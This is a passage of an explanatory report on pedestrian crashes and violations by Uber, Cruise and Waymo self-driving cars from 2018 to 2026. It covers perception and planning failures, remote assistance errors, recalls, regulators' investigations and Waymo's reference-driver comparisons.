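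The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had switched it off while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17 runs where it avoided her, the car did not have to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, which makes the result somewhat optimistic. But a track test by Thatcham Research, using a dummy pushing a bicycle, also found that an ordinary XC90 either avoided the collision or slowed substantially before impact.

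### The safety driver and the company

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. When police recreated the scene at the same time of night, an officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would have had between two and four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

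The NTSB also held Uber responsible for relying on a person to monitor an automated system, which people do badly. The less often such a system fails, the less carefully people watch it. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and that person also had to record unusual events on a tablet. The company had cameras pointing at its safety drivers but rarely checked the footage, and it had no safety division. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

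Even an attentive safety driver would have faced the interpretability gap. While the car was moving, the tablet showed the car's route and movement, so she apparently could not have seen that the software had misjudged which lane Herzberg was in. She would have seen a pedestrian ahead, presumably expected the car to slow down, and had to decide how long to wait before concluding that it wouldn't.

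### San Francisco: a forecast that was right until it wasn't

Cruise's software classified the pedestrian correctly, and the failures came later. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Both firms were working for Cruise. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the law firm's clients also included General Motors, whose internal discussions are missing from the report. The technical review relied on data from Cruise, and the published version has long redactions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both documents and judged the car much more severely than the two firms had.

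The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Nissan on the left. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. The robotaxi's software correctly predicted that she would leave its lane before it arrived. The car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. Koopman objects that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that speeding up leaves less time to react to a surprise.

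Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. By this point the robotaxi had forecast paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. According to Exponent, the software checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own, but not whether the woman and the Nissan might collide.

The table compares what someone watching could have known with what the software represented. Zero is the moment when the robotaxi hit her.

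| Seconds | What a witness could have known | What the software represented |
|---|---|---|
| −4.7 | A woman has stopped in front of a moving car | A pedestrian and a car, neither in the robotaxi's way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan has hit her | A pedestrian and a car, neither in the robotaxi's way |
| −2.0 to −0.3 | She is on the Nissan, then falls in front of the robotaxi | A pedestrian on and off, then an unidentified object |
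| 0 | The front of the robotaxi has hit her | A collision with the side of the car |
| 1.8 | She is underneath the robotaxi | A car that still needs to pull over |
| 5.8 | The robotaxi is dragging her | A car with a wheel problem |

Once the Nissan had hit her, the woman no longer looked or moved like an ordinary pedestrian. She was on its bonnet and then its roof for about 1.7 seconds before she fell face down into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi's software classified her only intermittently and did not connect the object on the ground with the woman it had been following. It did detect a generic obstacle in the road ahead and braked for it, but the command came only a quarter of a second before impact. The robotaxi slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before it hit her.

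### How a frontal impact became a side collision

Cruise's software worked out where an impact had occurred by looking up the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the impact. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from the lidars. They could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

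That mistake determined what the robotaxi did next. Its design called for an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but a milder response after a side collision, in which the car moved to the outermost lane before stopping for good. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

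The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. A camera on its left side captured her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent found that the car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. The wheel had turned differently because the woman's body resisted the car's movement. If the software had not detected a fault, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to Koopman.

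Cruise's remote assistance staff, who advise a driverless car from a distance without steering it, could also have understood the scene. They connected from Arizona within about five seconds, while the car was still moving. Interview notes quoted by Quinn Emanuel record one of them describing a "ped flung onto hood" and bumps that could be seen and heard. The law firm could not confirm this with the staff, and Fortune (2024) reported that it was still unclear exactly what they had seen. If the notes are accurate, someone hundreds of miles away understood within seconds something that the car's software never represented. But the robotaxi had started to pull over without waiting for advice.

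### Labels, memory and consequences

In Tempe, a stable "pedestrian" label might well have been enough, because the software would then have kept Herzberg's history and could have forecast her crossing. Keeping the history through every change of label would also have helped, since she was moving across the road however the software classified her, but the goals attached to "vehicle" and "bicycle" could still have distorted the forecast. Uber later changed the software to keep the history when the label changed and added crossing away from crosswalks as a possible goal. The only fact about people that these changes had to account for was that they sometimes cross in the middle of a block. In Uber's simulation, the newer software classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided the crash. The NTSB report doesn't separate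 the effect of each change.

Better classification would not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. After an impact, Cruise's software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so Exponent ruled out the intermittent label as a factor in the pull-over. The car needed to know where the woman was. A memory that a person had just been in front of it, and had not reappeared anywhere else, would have pointed to the space underneath. (Some symbolic methods keep hidden objects on record in this way.)

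Building in knowledge of a crash's consequences could have been even simpler. Anyone who has just hit a person knows that the person may be under the car, and that moving it could make the injuries much worse. Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating. Without solving the perception problem, an engineer can program the car to stay still after any collision that may involve a person until someone has checked. Koopman recommends a similar rule. A car that follows it will sometimes block traffic after a minor bump, and Koopman suggests that public anger about stranded robotaxis may have pushed Cruise towards moving its cars quickly.

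It is harder to say whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane, which left no time to process what had happened. Exponent assumed that a human driver would take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. That makes at least 3.1 seconds, but the Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so a driver who waited for the first collision before reacting would have been slightly too late.

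But the woman had stopped in front of the Nissan 4.7 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. On the same assumptions, a driver who reacted to that would have had enough time, even at the slow end of the range. Some drivers would have eased off when they saw a pedestrian stranded in the next lane, but many probably would not, given how often the novices in Crundall's experiments missed a developing hazard. According to Koopman, Cruise staff dismissed tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as an "insane hypothetical". This seems fair for her path through the air, which nobody could have predicted, but a car could have slowed down without predicting it. Exponent itself listed the lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

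### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after Herzberg's death, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. Testing resumed in December 2018, but a year later it was still limited to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Besides the changes to forecasting, Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and created a separate safety department. The city of Tempe replaced the brick pattern with rocks that are hard to walk on.

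Government oversight changed more slowly. The NTSB recommended that Arizona examine each company's safety plans before allowing tests, and criticised the state for taking no steps towards this by November 2019. The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to require companies to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary.

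By 2023 NHTSA required a report within a day of a crash like the one in San Francisco. Cruise's first report left out the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met officials the next morning, but in most of those meetings Cruise relied on a video to show it, without mentioning it aloud. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise had tried to mislead regulators, and that poor internet connections had probably kept some of them from seeing the whole video. Cruise's leaders admitted that they had never told the media about the dragging.

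California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pull-over. On 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

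## Robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began driving past school buses that were letting children on or off, often after first slowing or stopping for them. This failure differed from those of the Uber and Cruise cars, which lost track of the people in front of them. School districts in Texas and Georgia recorded more than 30 of these violations, some after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. No injuries have been reported.

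When an American school bus stops for children, its driver turns on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign on a hinged arm. In Texas, other drivers must then stop and stay stopped, in both directions if the road is undivided. The bus is a cue, like the ball, because it hides part of the road and a child may walk out in front of it. The bus should be much easier for software to handle, because software can obey the lights without representing or inferring anything about children.

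### A bus that should not be held up

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed that December. Its software treats public buses and school buses as priority vehicles, which a robotaxi should avoid holding up. This usually makes sense, for example when a robotaxi has stopped where a bus needs to turn. But a robotaxi that was already yielding to a school bus could determine that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and start moving again to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

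Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which it deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, cars waiting for school buses began to determine that they were blocking a priority vehicle. Waymo did not say what was wrong with the new forecasts. Perhaps they predicted that the bus would pull away sooner than it did, but that is a guess. The change to prediction led to a fault in planning, through an existing priority rule that had not caused this behaviour before.

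The two meanings of a school bus hardly conflict for a person. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the bus won't move until its driver has closed the door and turned off the signals, so a car gains nothing by getting out of its way. Anyone who understands the flashing lights knows that they have to stop and that stopping doesn't hold up the bus. Waymo's software apparently had both meanings but not the fact that the bus stays stopped while its signals are on.

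To fix the problem, the new software prioritises staying still for a bus with its signals on over getting out of another vehicle's way. That should produce the right behaviour whether or not the software represents why the bus has stopped. If another object also has two meanings, an engineer will probably have to find that conflict and set its priorities separately.

Waymo also told NHTSA that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past. This is weak reassurance, because the car would still have to react to a child who may appear very close to it. If a child stepped out from in front of the bus 3 metres ahead of the robotaxi, the car could stop in time only at speeds below about 10.5 mph, given the 0.3-second delay and hard braking assumed earlier for the ball.

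### Seeing the signals or missing them

Waymo's explanation applies to cars that detected a school bus, yielded and then left too early. A car that failed to detect the signals would have a perception problem, which reordering the car's priorities wouldn't fix. The video that started the federal investigation may show this kind of failure.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right-hand side of a stopped school bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, steered round the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and drove away along the bus's left side, past the extended stop arm. Waymo said the car couldn't detect the bus's signals because the bus was partly blocking a driveway, according to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*.

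That could explain why the car set off. It is a less convincing explanation for why the car then crossed in front of the bus, where there are normally more red lights. A human driver would also have noticed the children. When children are getting off a school bus, other drivers almost certainly have to stop, even if they can't see its lights.

The videos from Austin are hard to interpret too. Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025) describes several clips in which cars slow or stop and then roll past, which fits Waymo's explanation. But Koopman objects that in many others the cars never visibly slowed. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it had described, while the Austin school district counted 19 violations over roughly the same period. At least seven violations therefore had another cause, or Waymo had not traced them to this fault or had no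 citation for them.

Another possible explanation is that the cars treat the stop sign on a bus like one on a post. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, says in School Transportation News's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some don't stop at all. A driver can stop at a sign on a post, check the road and go, but has to wait at a bus until its sign folds away. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman gives this difference as an example of something a network trained end to end might struggle to learn, though he doesn't claim that it caused the violations.

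A car might stop and then drive past the bus either because it confused the two signs or to avoid holding the bus up. A camera on the bus would record the same thing in both cases, and only the car's internal data could show the reason. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for video of each incident, along with the car's planned path and its forecasts for other road users. Where the behaviour was still not "fully interpretable", Waymo was to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. Most of that information is still not public.

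### How many violations, and when

Reports of the violations give different totals, mostly because they stop at different dates.

| Date | What happened | Violations recorded so far |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car drives round a school bus in Atlanta | |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the new software | |
| 20 November | The Austin school district asks Waymo to stay off the road at bus times | Austin 19 |
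| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 cars | |
| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB opens its own investigation | Austin 23 or 24, Atlanta 9 |
| 25 March | A Waymo car passes another bus in Austin | At least one more |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked | NHTSA's total is confidential |

The first Austin total comes from Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the school district to Waymo. It put the average at 1.5 violations a week. In one case, a car drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, but Waymo refused.

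The district also complained that five violations had happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place. Hoodline reported that the 19 clips ended on 14 November, so the five happened while Waymo was still installing the software, and some of those cars may not have received it yet. This conflicts with TechCrunch's report that the five came after 17 November, which would mean that the completed fix had failed almost at once.

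Later violations are better evidence against the fix. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four between the November update and late January. School Transportation News put the Austin district's total at 24 by mid-January, but two weeks later *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gave 23 for Austin and nine for Atlanta. The different dates can't explain the gap, because the later Austin count is lower. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reported another violation on 25 March.

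In the United States, a recall can be a formal record of a software update. Waymo's December recall recorded its November update, which the company had finished installing more than three weeks before it filed. In an email of 24 November (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo planned a recall, and the company decided on one eight days later. Koopman counts the November update and the recall as separate failures, but the recall report describes only the November software.

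Waymo kept working on the problem. In early December, Hafezizadeh lent it a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours of tests. Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterwards. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin, for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that it was reviewing data from this work on different light patterns and conditions. That suggests it was also trying to improve how the cars detected the signals, which the recall report had hardly mentioned.

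### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the November 2025 software was an adequate remedy and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed, but NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software, as Engadget reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

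This doesn't match the public counts. Nineteen of the roughly 25 known violations in Austin happened before the installation was complete, so NHTSA must be counting incidents that the district has not publicised. The filing lists eight citations from Austin and marks the number of manufacturer reports as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo probably reported many of the incidents missing from the public counts, because NHTSA had ordered it to hand over every incident it knew of.

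If so, school districts see only part of the problem. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, whereas Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on someone catching a robotaxi in the act. Waymo's own first known case, on 22 September, came from its internal monitoring and led to no citation. (That was also the date of the Atlanta video, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has said that the two are the same event.)

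Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but the cars did not necessarily get worse. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while NHTSA had most of a year afterwards to collect reports, so the rate per encounter could have fallen a lot. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many times each car had met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number, but the agency has not published the answer. Still, a fix that removed the main cause should not have left so many incidents to investigate.

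Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it. But Austin's cameras had been catching more than one Waymo car a week the previous autumn, so several months without a citation would be a substantial improvement if the cars were still driving there at bus times.

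### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the violations after the fix had a cause that Waymo's recall report does not cover. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. The weather was clear and dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

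Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road. A remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, one of which was Waymo's.

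The software acted correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. It had correctly detected a possible school bus with its signals on, and it had stopped the car while it checked. In San Francisco, by contrast, Cruise's remote staff apparently understood what its software had missed.

Nobody has explained why the worker said no. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asks whether the worker held a US driving licence and whether the connection was slow. About half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas and need only a local licence, but this worker was in Michigan. Waymo says the average delay to its American staff is 150 milliseconds. A delay that short seems unlikely to explain the mistake, since the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. It would help to know what the worker could see, how large the bus appeared on the screen and how long people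 usually take to answer such questions.

Waymo told Markey's office that its software can reject suggestions from remote staff. The incident casts doubt on this, as the report argues. Lidar data would contradict an instruction to drive through a wall, but when a car requests help because its data about a signal are unclear, those data may be too weak to contradict the answer.

The car could treat the answer from remote staff as fallible evidence and stay where it was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software starts with a 70 per cent chance that the bus's signals are on, and that remote staff get such questions wrong 5 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "no" reduces the chance to about 11 per cent, or 1 in 9. That is still far too high to justify driving past when the car can wait until the bus leaves.

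NHTSA had asked Waymo about this weakness nearly six weeks earlier, in December. It told the company to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria by which the software or a person could decide that a car may proceed. Markey's office asked seven companies more broadly how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer. The public therefore has no way to tell how often remote staff give wrong answers like the one on East Oltorf Street.

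The NTSB has since added the 25 March violation to its investigation. It had not published a probable cause by autumn 2026, and its account of the events of 12 January remains preliminary. When the investigation opened, CBS News reported that it could take 12 to 14 months.

### Which human driver?

Waymo has said it is confident that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. That is a low standard in Austin, where human drivers illegally pass the school district's buses a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the cameras arrived.

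Koopman compares those violations with the number of vehicles. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, against roughly 1 per 100 for everyone else. But each Waymo car drove about 1,000 miles a week, based on NHTSA's figures from October 2025, perhaps four or five times as far as a typical private car. Per mile, Waymo's cars therefore had two or three times as many violations as human drivers. The difference is larger if the 7,000 covers a full year, because Waymo's 24 took only about five months. These estimates are very rough and mostly describe the software before the fix, but they don't support Waymo's claim.

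Koopman also argues that people learn from a ticket, since about 98 per cent of the drivers who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. But if only about 1 per cent of drivers get caught at all, most would avoid a second ticket by luck. The fall in the yearly total is better evidence that the cameras changed how people drive.

On 12 January, a robotaxi that copied the surrounding traffic would have passed the bus without stopping. A network trained on recordings of such streets could learn to do the same. In the case from the district's November letter, the Waymo car drove through a junction where every other vehicle had stopped, and stopping with them would have kept the student safer. The behaviour of nearby drivers is useful evidence about a street, but a robotaxi can't use it as the standard for obeying a rule that thousands of people break.

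Koopman's standard is a careful and competent human driver in the same situation. For a school bus, that driver's behaviour is easy to specify because the law already requires drivers to stop and wait for the signals to go off. Koopman suggests that Waymo could go further and treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights appear to show. Its cars would sometimes wait needlessly behind an empty bus, which passengers would probably find annoying. But the cars would no longer need to read the lights correctly or ask someone in Michigan to do it.

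## The child who stepped out between cars in Santa Monica, 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out between two stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard. Unlike Uber's and Cruise's cars, it apparently did not misread the person it hit. The dispute is about how fast it was going before it could detect her.

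### A queue outside a school

The best account so far is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the car and a school surveillance camera. At about 8:30 am, the robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street, at a stop sign in front of an elementary school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody on board. The weather was clear and the road dry.

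Five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth through its right rear door, on the side away from the robotaxi. She moved towards the front of the vehicle, then crossed quickly through the gap between it and the one ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban, which is an SUV tall enough to hide a child.

The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit the girl near its right front headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost crossed its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane, whereas Cruise's car had set off again with a woman underneath. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. The fire department examined the girl and released her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near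 Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

There were plenty of cues that a child might step into the street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions normal drop-off hours, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. A parent would probably also notice the queue, since people stuck in line outside a school sometimes let their children out early. The robotaxi had also just stopped in front of the school.

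These cues lasted much longer than a ball rolling out from between two cars would, though they didn't show which gap a child might come from. A model that needs two seconds to reason about a scene may be too slow to react to the ball, but here it could have started reasoning while the car was still on Pearl Street. A map with the school's location and hours would have been enough to justify some extra caution.

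The two agencies describe the vehicle that hid the girl differently. NHTSA wrote five days after the collision that she ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, citing the video, later wrote that the SUV was in a queue at a stop sign. The difference could matter because, if the software treated the five vehicles as ordinary traffic waiting to move, it had less reason to predict that anyone would get out. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has said how the software represented them.

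### The end of the 15 mph zone

The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph. About 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, the car had left a school zone with a limit of 15 mph. Newton argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car was therefore probably speeding moments before the crash.

That doesn't follow from the published figures. At the braking rate assumed earlier for the ball, 7 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres. A delay of 0.3 seconds before braking adds 2.3 metres. The girl therefore came into view roughly 6 metres ahead of the car, when it was already about 6 metres past the end of the slower zone. A car leaving that zone at exactly 15 mph could reach 17 mph in 6 metres by accelerating at about 1 metre per second squared, which is ordinary for a car that has just turned at a junction. It may have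 been speeding or it may not, and only its speed record can settle this. (Newton also credits the NTSB with finding that the car did not behave recklessly. The preliminary account contains no such finding.)

The car was also going well below the speed limit that applied at the time. Its planner may have been allowing for the blocked view, as Waymo says its cars do at blind bends, or the car may still have been picking up speed after the turn. If it had been going at a steady 25 mph, it would have hit her at about 21 mph, on the same assumptions. Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit near schools, which many people don't, and that a faster car would have hurt her much more.

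### Waymo's attentive human

Waymo published its defence, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), on 28 January. The company said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the comparison is right, the car's quick reaction made the impact much less severe.

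The 14 mph figure comes from a reference driver model, which calculates what an attentive human driver would have done in the same situation. Waymo did not show its calculation for the figure, but it has published the model. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) introduces it as NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. This driver is never drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone. Waymo says no human is this consistent, which makes NIEON a stricter standard than the average driver.

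The model first estimates when the human would react. Researchers traditionally used fixed reaction times. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, cite an influential set: 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for an event the driver expects, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected one and 1.5 seconds for a sudden intrusion. They object that people react faster in more urgent situations. In experiments where a vehicle ahead braked, average reaction times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and details of the situation, mainly how closely the driver was following, explained 88 per cent of the variation.

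Choosing when to start timing a driver's reaction is also hard. A driver approaching a red light behind another car expects to see its brake lights and may already be slowing down. Engström and colleagues therefore start timing when something contradicts the driver's expectations. Evidence then builds up until it crosses a threshold and the driver brakes or swerves. A low threshold makes the driver react quickly but also overreact to harmless events, while a high one makes the driver react too late.

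One standard measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the driver gave to what happened:

surprise = −log₂ *p*

A child stepping into the road produces about 10 bits of surprise if the driver had put the chance at 1 in 1,000, but only about 2.6 bits if a ball had already raised it to 1 in 6, as in the earlier example. Less surprise does not necessarily mean a later reaction, because a driver who thinks a child might appear has usually slowed down already. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes using such measures both within driving software and to test it.

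The version that Waymo used for crash comparisons is simpler. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe it in a paper that Waymo first released in 2022. It works in this order:

1. The modelled human starts with the same speed and path as the robotaxi.
2. An analyst takes the driver's initial expectation from a library of scenarios, along with the surprising alternative. For Santa Monica, the expectation was presumably that nobody would come out of the queue.
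3. Following written rules, the analyst marks when the surprising evidence begins and when it ends.
4. A statistical model, fitted to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, converts the interval between those two moments into a single reaction time. A shorter interval gives a faster reaction.
5. The modelled human then brakes. The deceleration grows by 30 metres per second squared every second until it reaches 8.3 metres per second squared, which takes just under 0.3 seconds.
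6. The simulation also tries swerving to each side while braking, but rules out swerves that leave the road or hit a kerb or sign.

By these braking figures, Waymo's modelled human would have been braking for only about 0.3 seconds at contact, having slowed from 17 to 14 mph. If the robotaxi braked equally hard, it must have started about a quarter of a second earlier to make contact at 6 mph instead of 14.

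If the robotaxi took 0.3 seconds to start braking, the modelled human took about 0.55 seconds, which is fast compared with the traditional figure of 1.5 seconds for a sudden intrusion. At 17 mph, anyone who needed more than about 0.8 seconds would have hit the girl before braking. If anything, the reaction time in Waymo's comparison favours the human driver.

### One mile per hour

The weakness is in the first step, which gives the modelled human the robotaxi's speed, so both are doing 17 mph when the girl appears. Waymo's figure therefore describes someone put behind the wheel at that moment, and leaves out any anticipation a driver might have had on seeing the children, the crossing guard or the queue.

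Scanlon and colleagues separate conflict avoidance, which keeps a driver out of danger, from collision avoidance, the emergency braking and steering once danger arises. Their examples of conflict avoidance include obeying the speed limit and "managing occlusions", which means driving suitably where something blocks the view. NIEON covers only collision avoidance. This design was sensible for their purpose, because giving both drivers the same approach isolates how well each reacts, but it can't show whether a careful person would have hit the girl.

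Waymo's own research suggests that the missing part is large. In simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo found that its car prevented more than half of the avoidable collisions without any emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early for a vehicle about to turn. In the 16 cases that became emergencies, the car prevented 12 collisions and the modelled human 10, so the car's faster reactions prevented only two more, though it reduced the risk of serious injury more than the human in every case.

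In Santa Monica, a small difference in the starting speed would have been enough. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over any given distance, as in the stopping-distance formula used for the ball. The robotaxi's braking removed:

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

The square root of 253 is 15.9, so with the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at just under 16 mph would have stopped before it touched her. This assumes constant braking and that the girl took the same path at the same time. It also ignores the delay before braking, during which a slower car covers less ground. A 0.3-second delay raises the threshold to a little over 16 mph. From 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet earlier, the car would have stopped about 0.7 metres short of her.

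The car might have missed the girl without stopping. She had almost crossed its path when it hit her, so if it had arrived slightly later, she could have got clear, as Herzberg did in most of Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash.

To avoid the collision, a human with the reaction time implied by Waymo's figures would have had to be going no faster than about 13 mph. Some drivers would pass a line of cars outside a school that slowly, but many would go faster than the robotaxi did. Waymo's statement therefore supports only the conclusion that, from 17 mph, the car did better than a very good human would have, which is narrower than its wording suggests. Whether the car should have been going 17 mph is a separate question, and its speed determined whether there was a collision.

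In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a reference model that could address this, called ReD (Reference Driver). Waymo says ReD can also represent how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict in the first place. If Waymo used ReD to set the speed along 24th Street, the result would be a much better test than the 14 mph figure, but the announcement includes no result for Santa Monica. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026), the research behind ReD, tested three conflicts with other vehicles: one that braked suddenly ahead, one that swerved across from the oncoming lane and one that failed to give way at a junction. None involved a pedestrian, so ReD would first need to be checked against how people drive past a queue outside a school.

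### The federal investigations

On 28 January, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, a question that Waymo's comparison doesn't address. The evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA will examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to the posted speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. No findings appear to be public yet. A separate query, which NHTSA opened in November 2026, concerns school buses.

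The NTSB released its preliminary account on 3 March. In September 2026 it still listed every aspect of the crash as under investigation and had not named a probable cause. It intends to issue safety recommendations. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol also met Waymo to review the collision, KQED reported, and the department is working with both federal agencies.

The speed record from 24th Street would help investigators, as would the software's reason for choosing 17 mph. If the planner slowed the car because of the queue, they could ask whether it slowed enough. If it ignored the queue, the case would look more like the ball in the road.

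### Planning for someone out of sight

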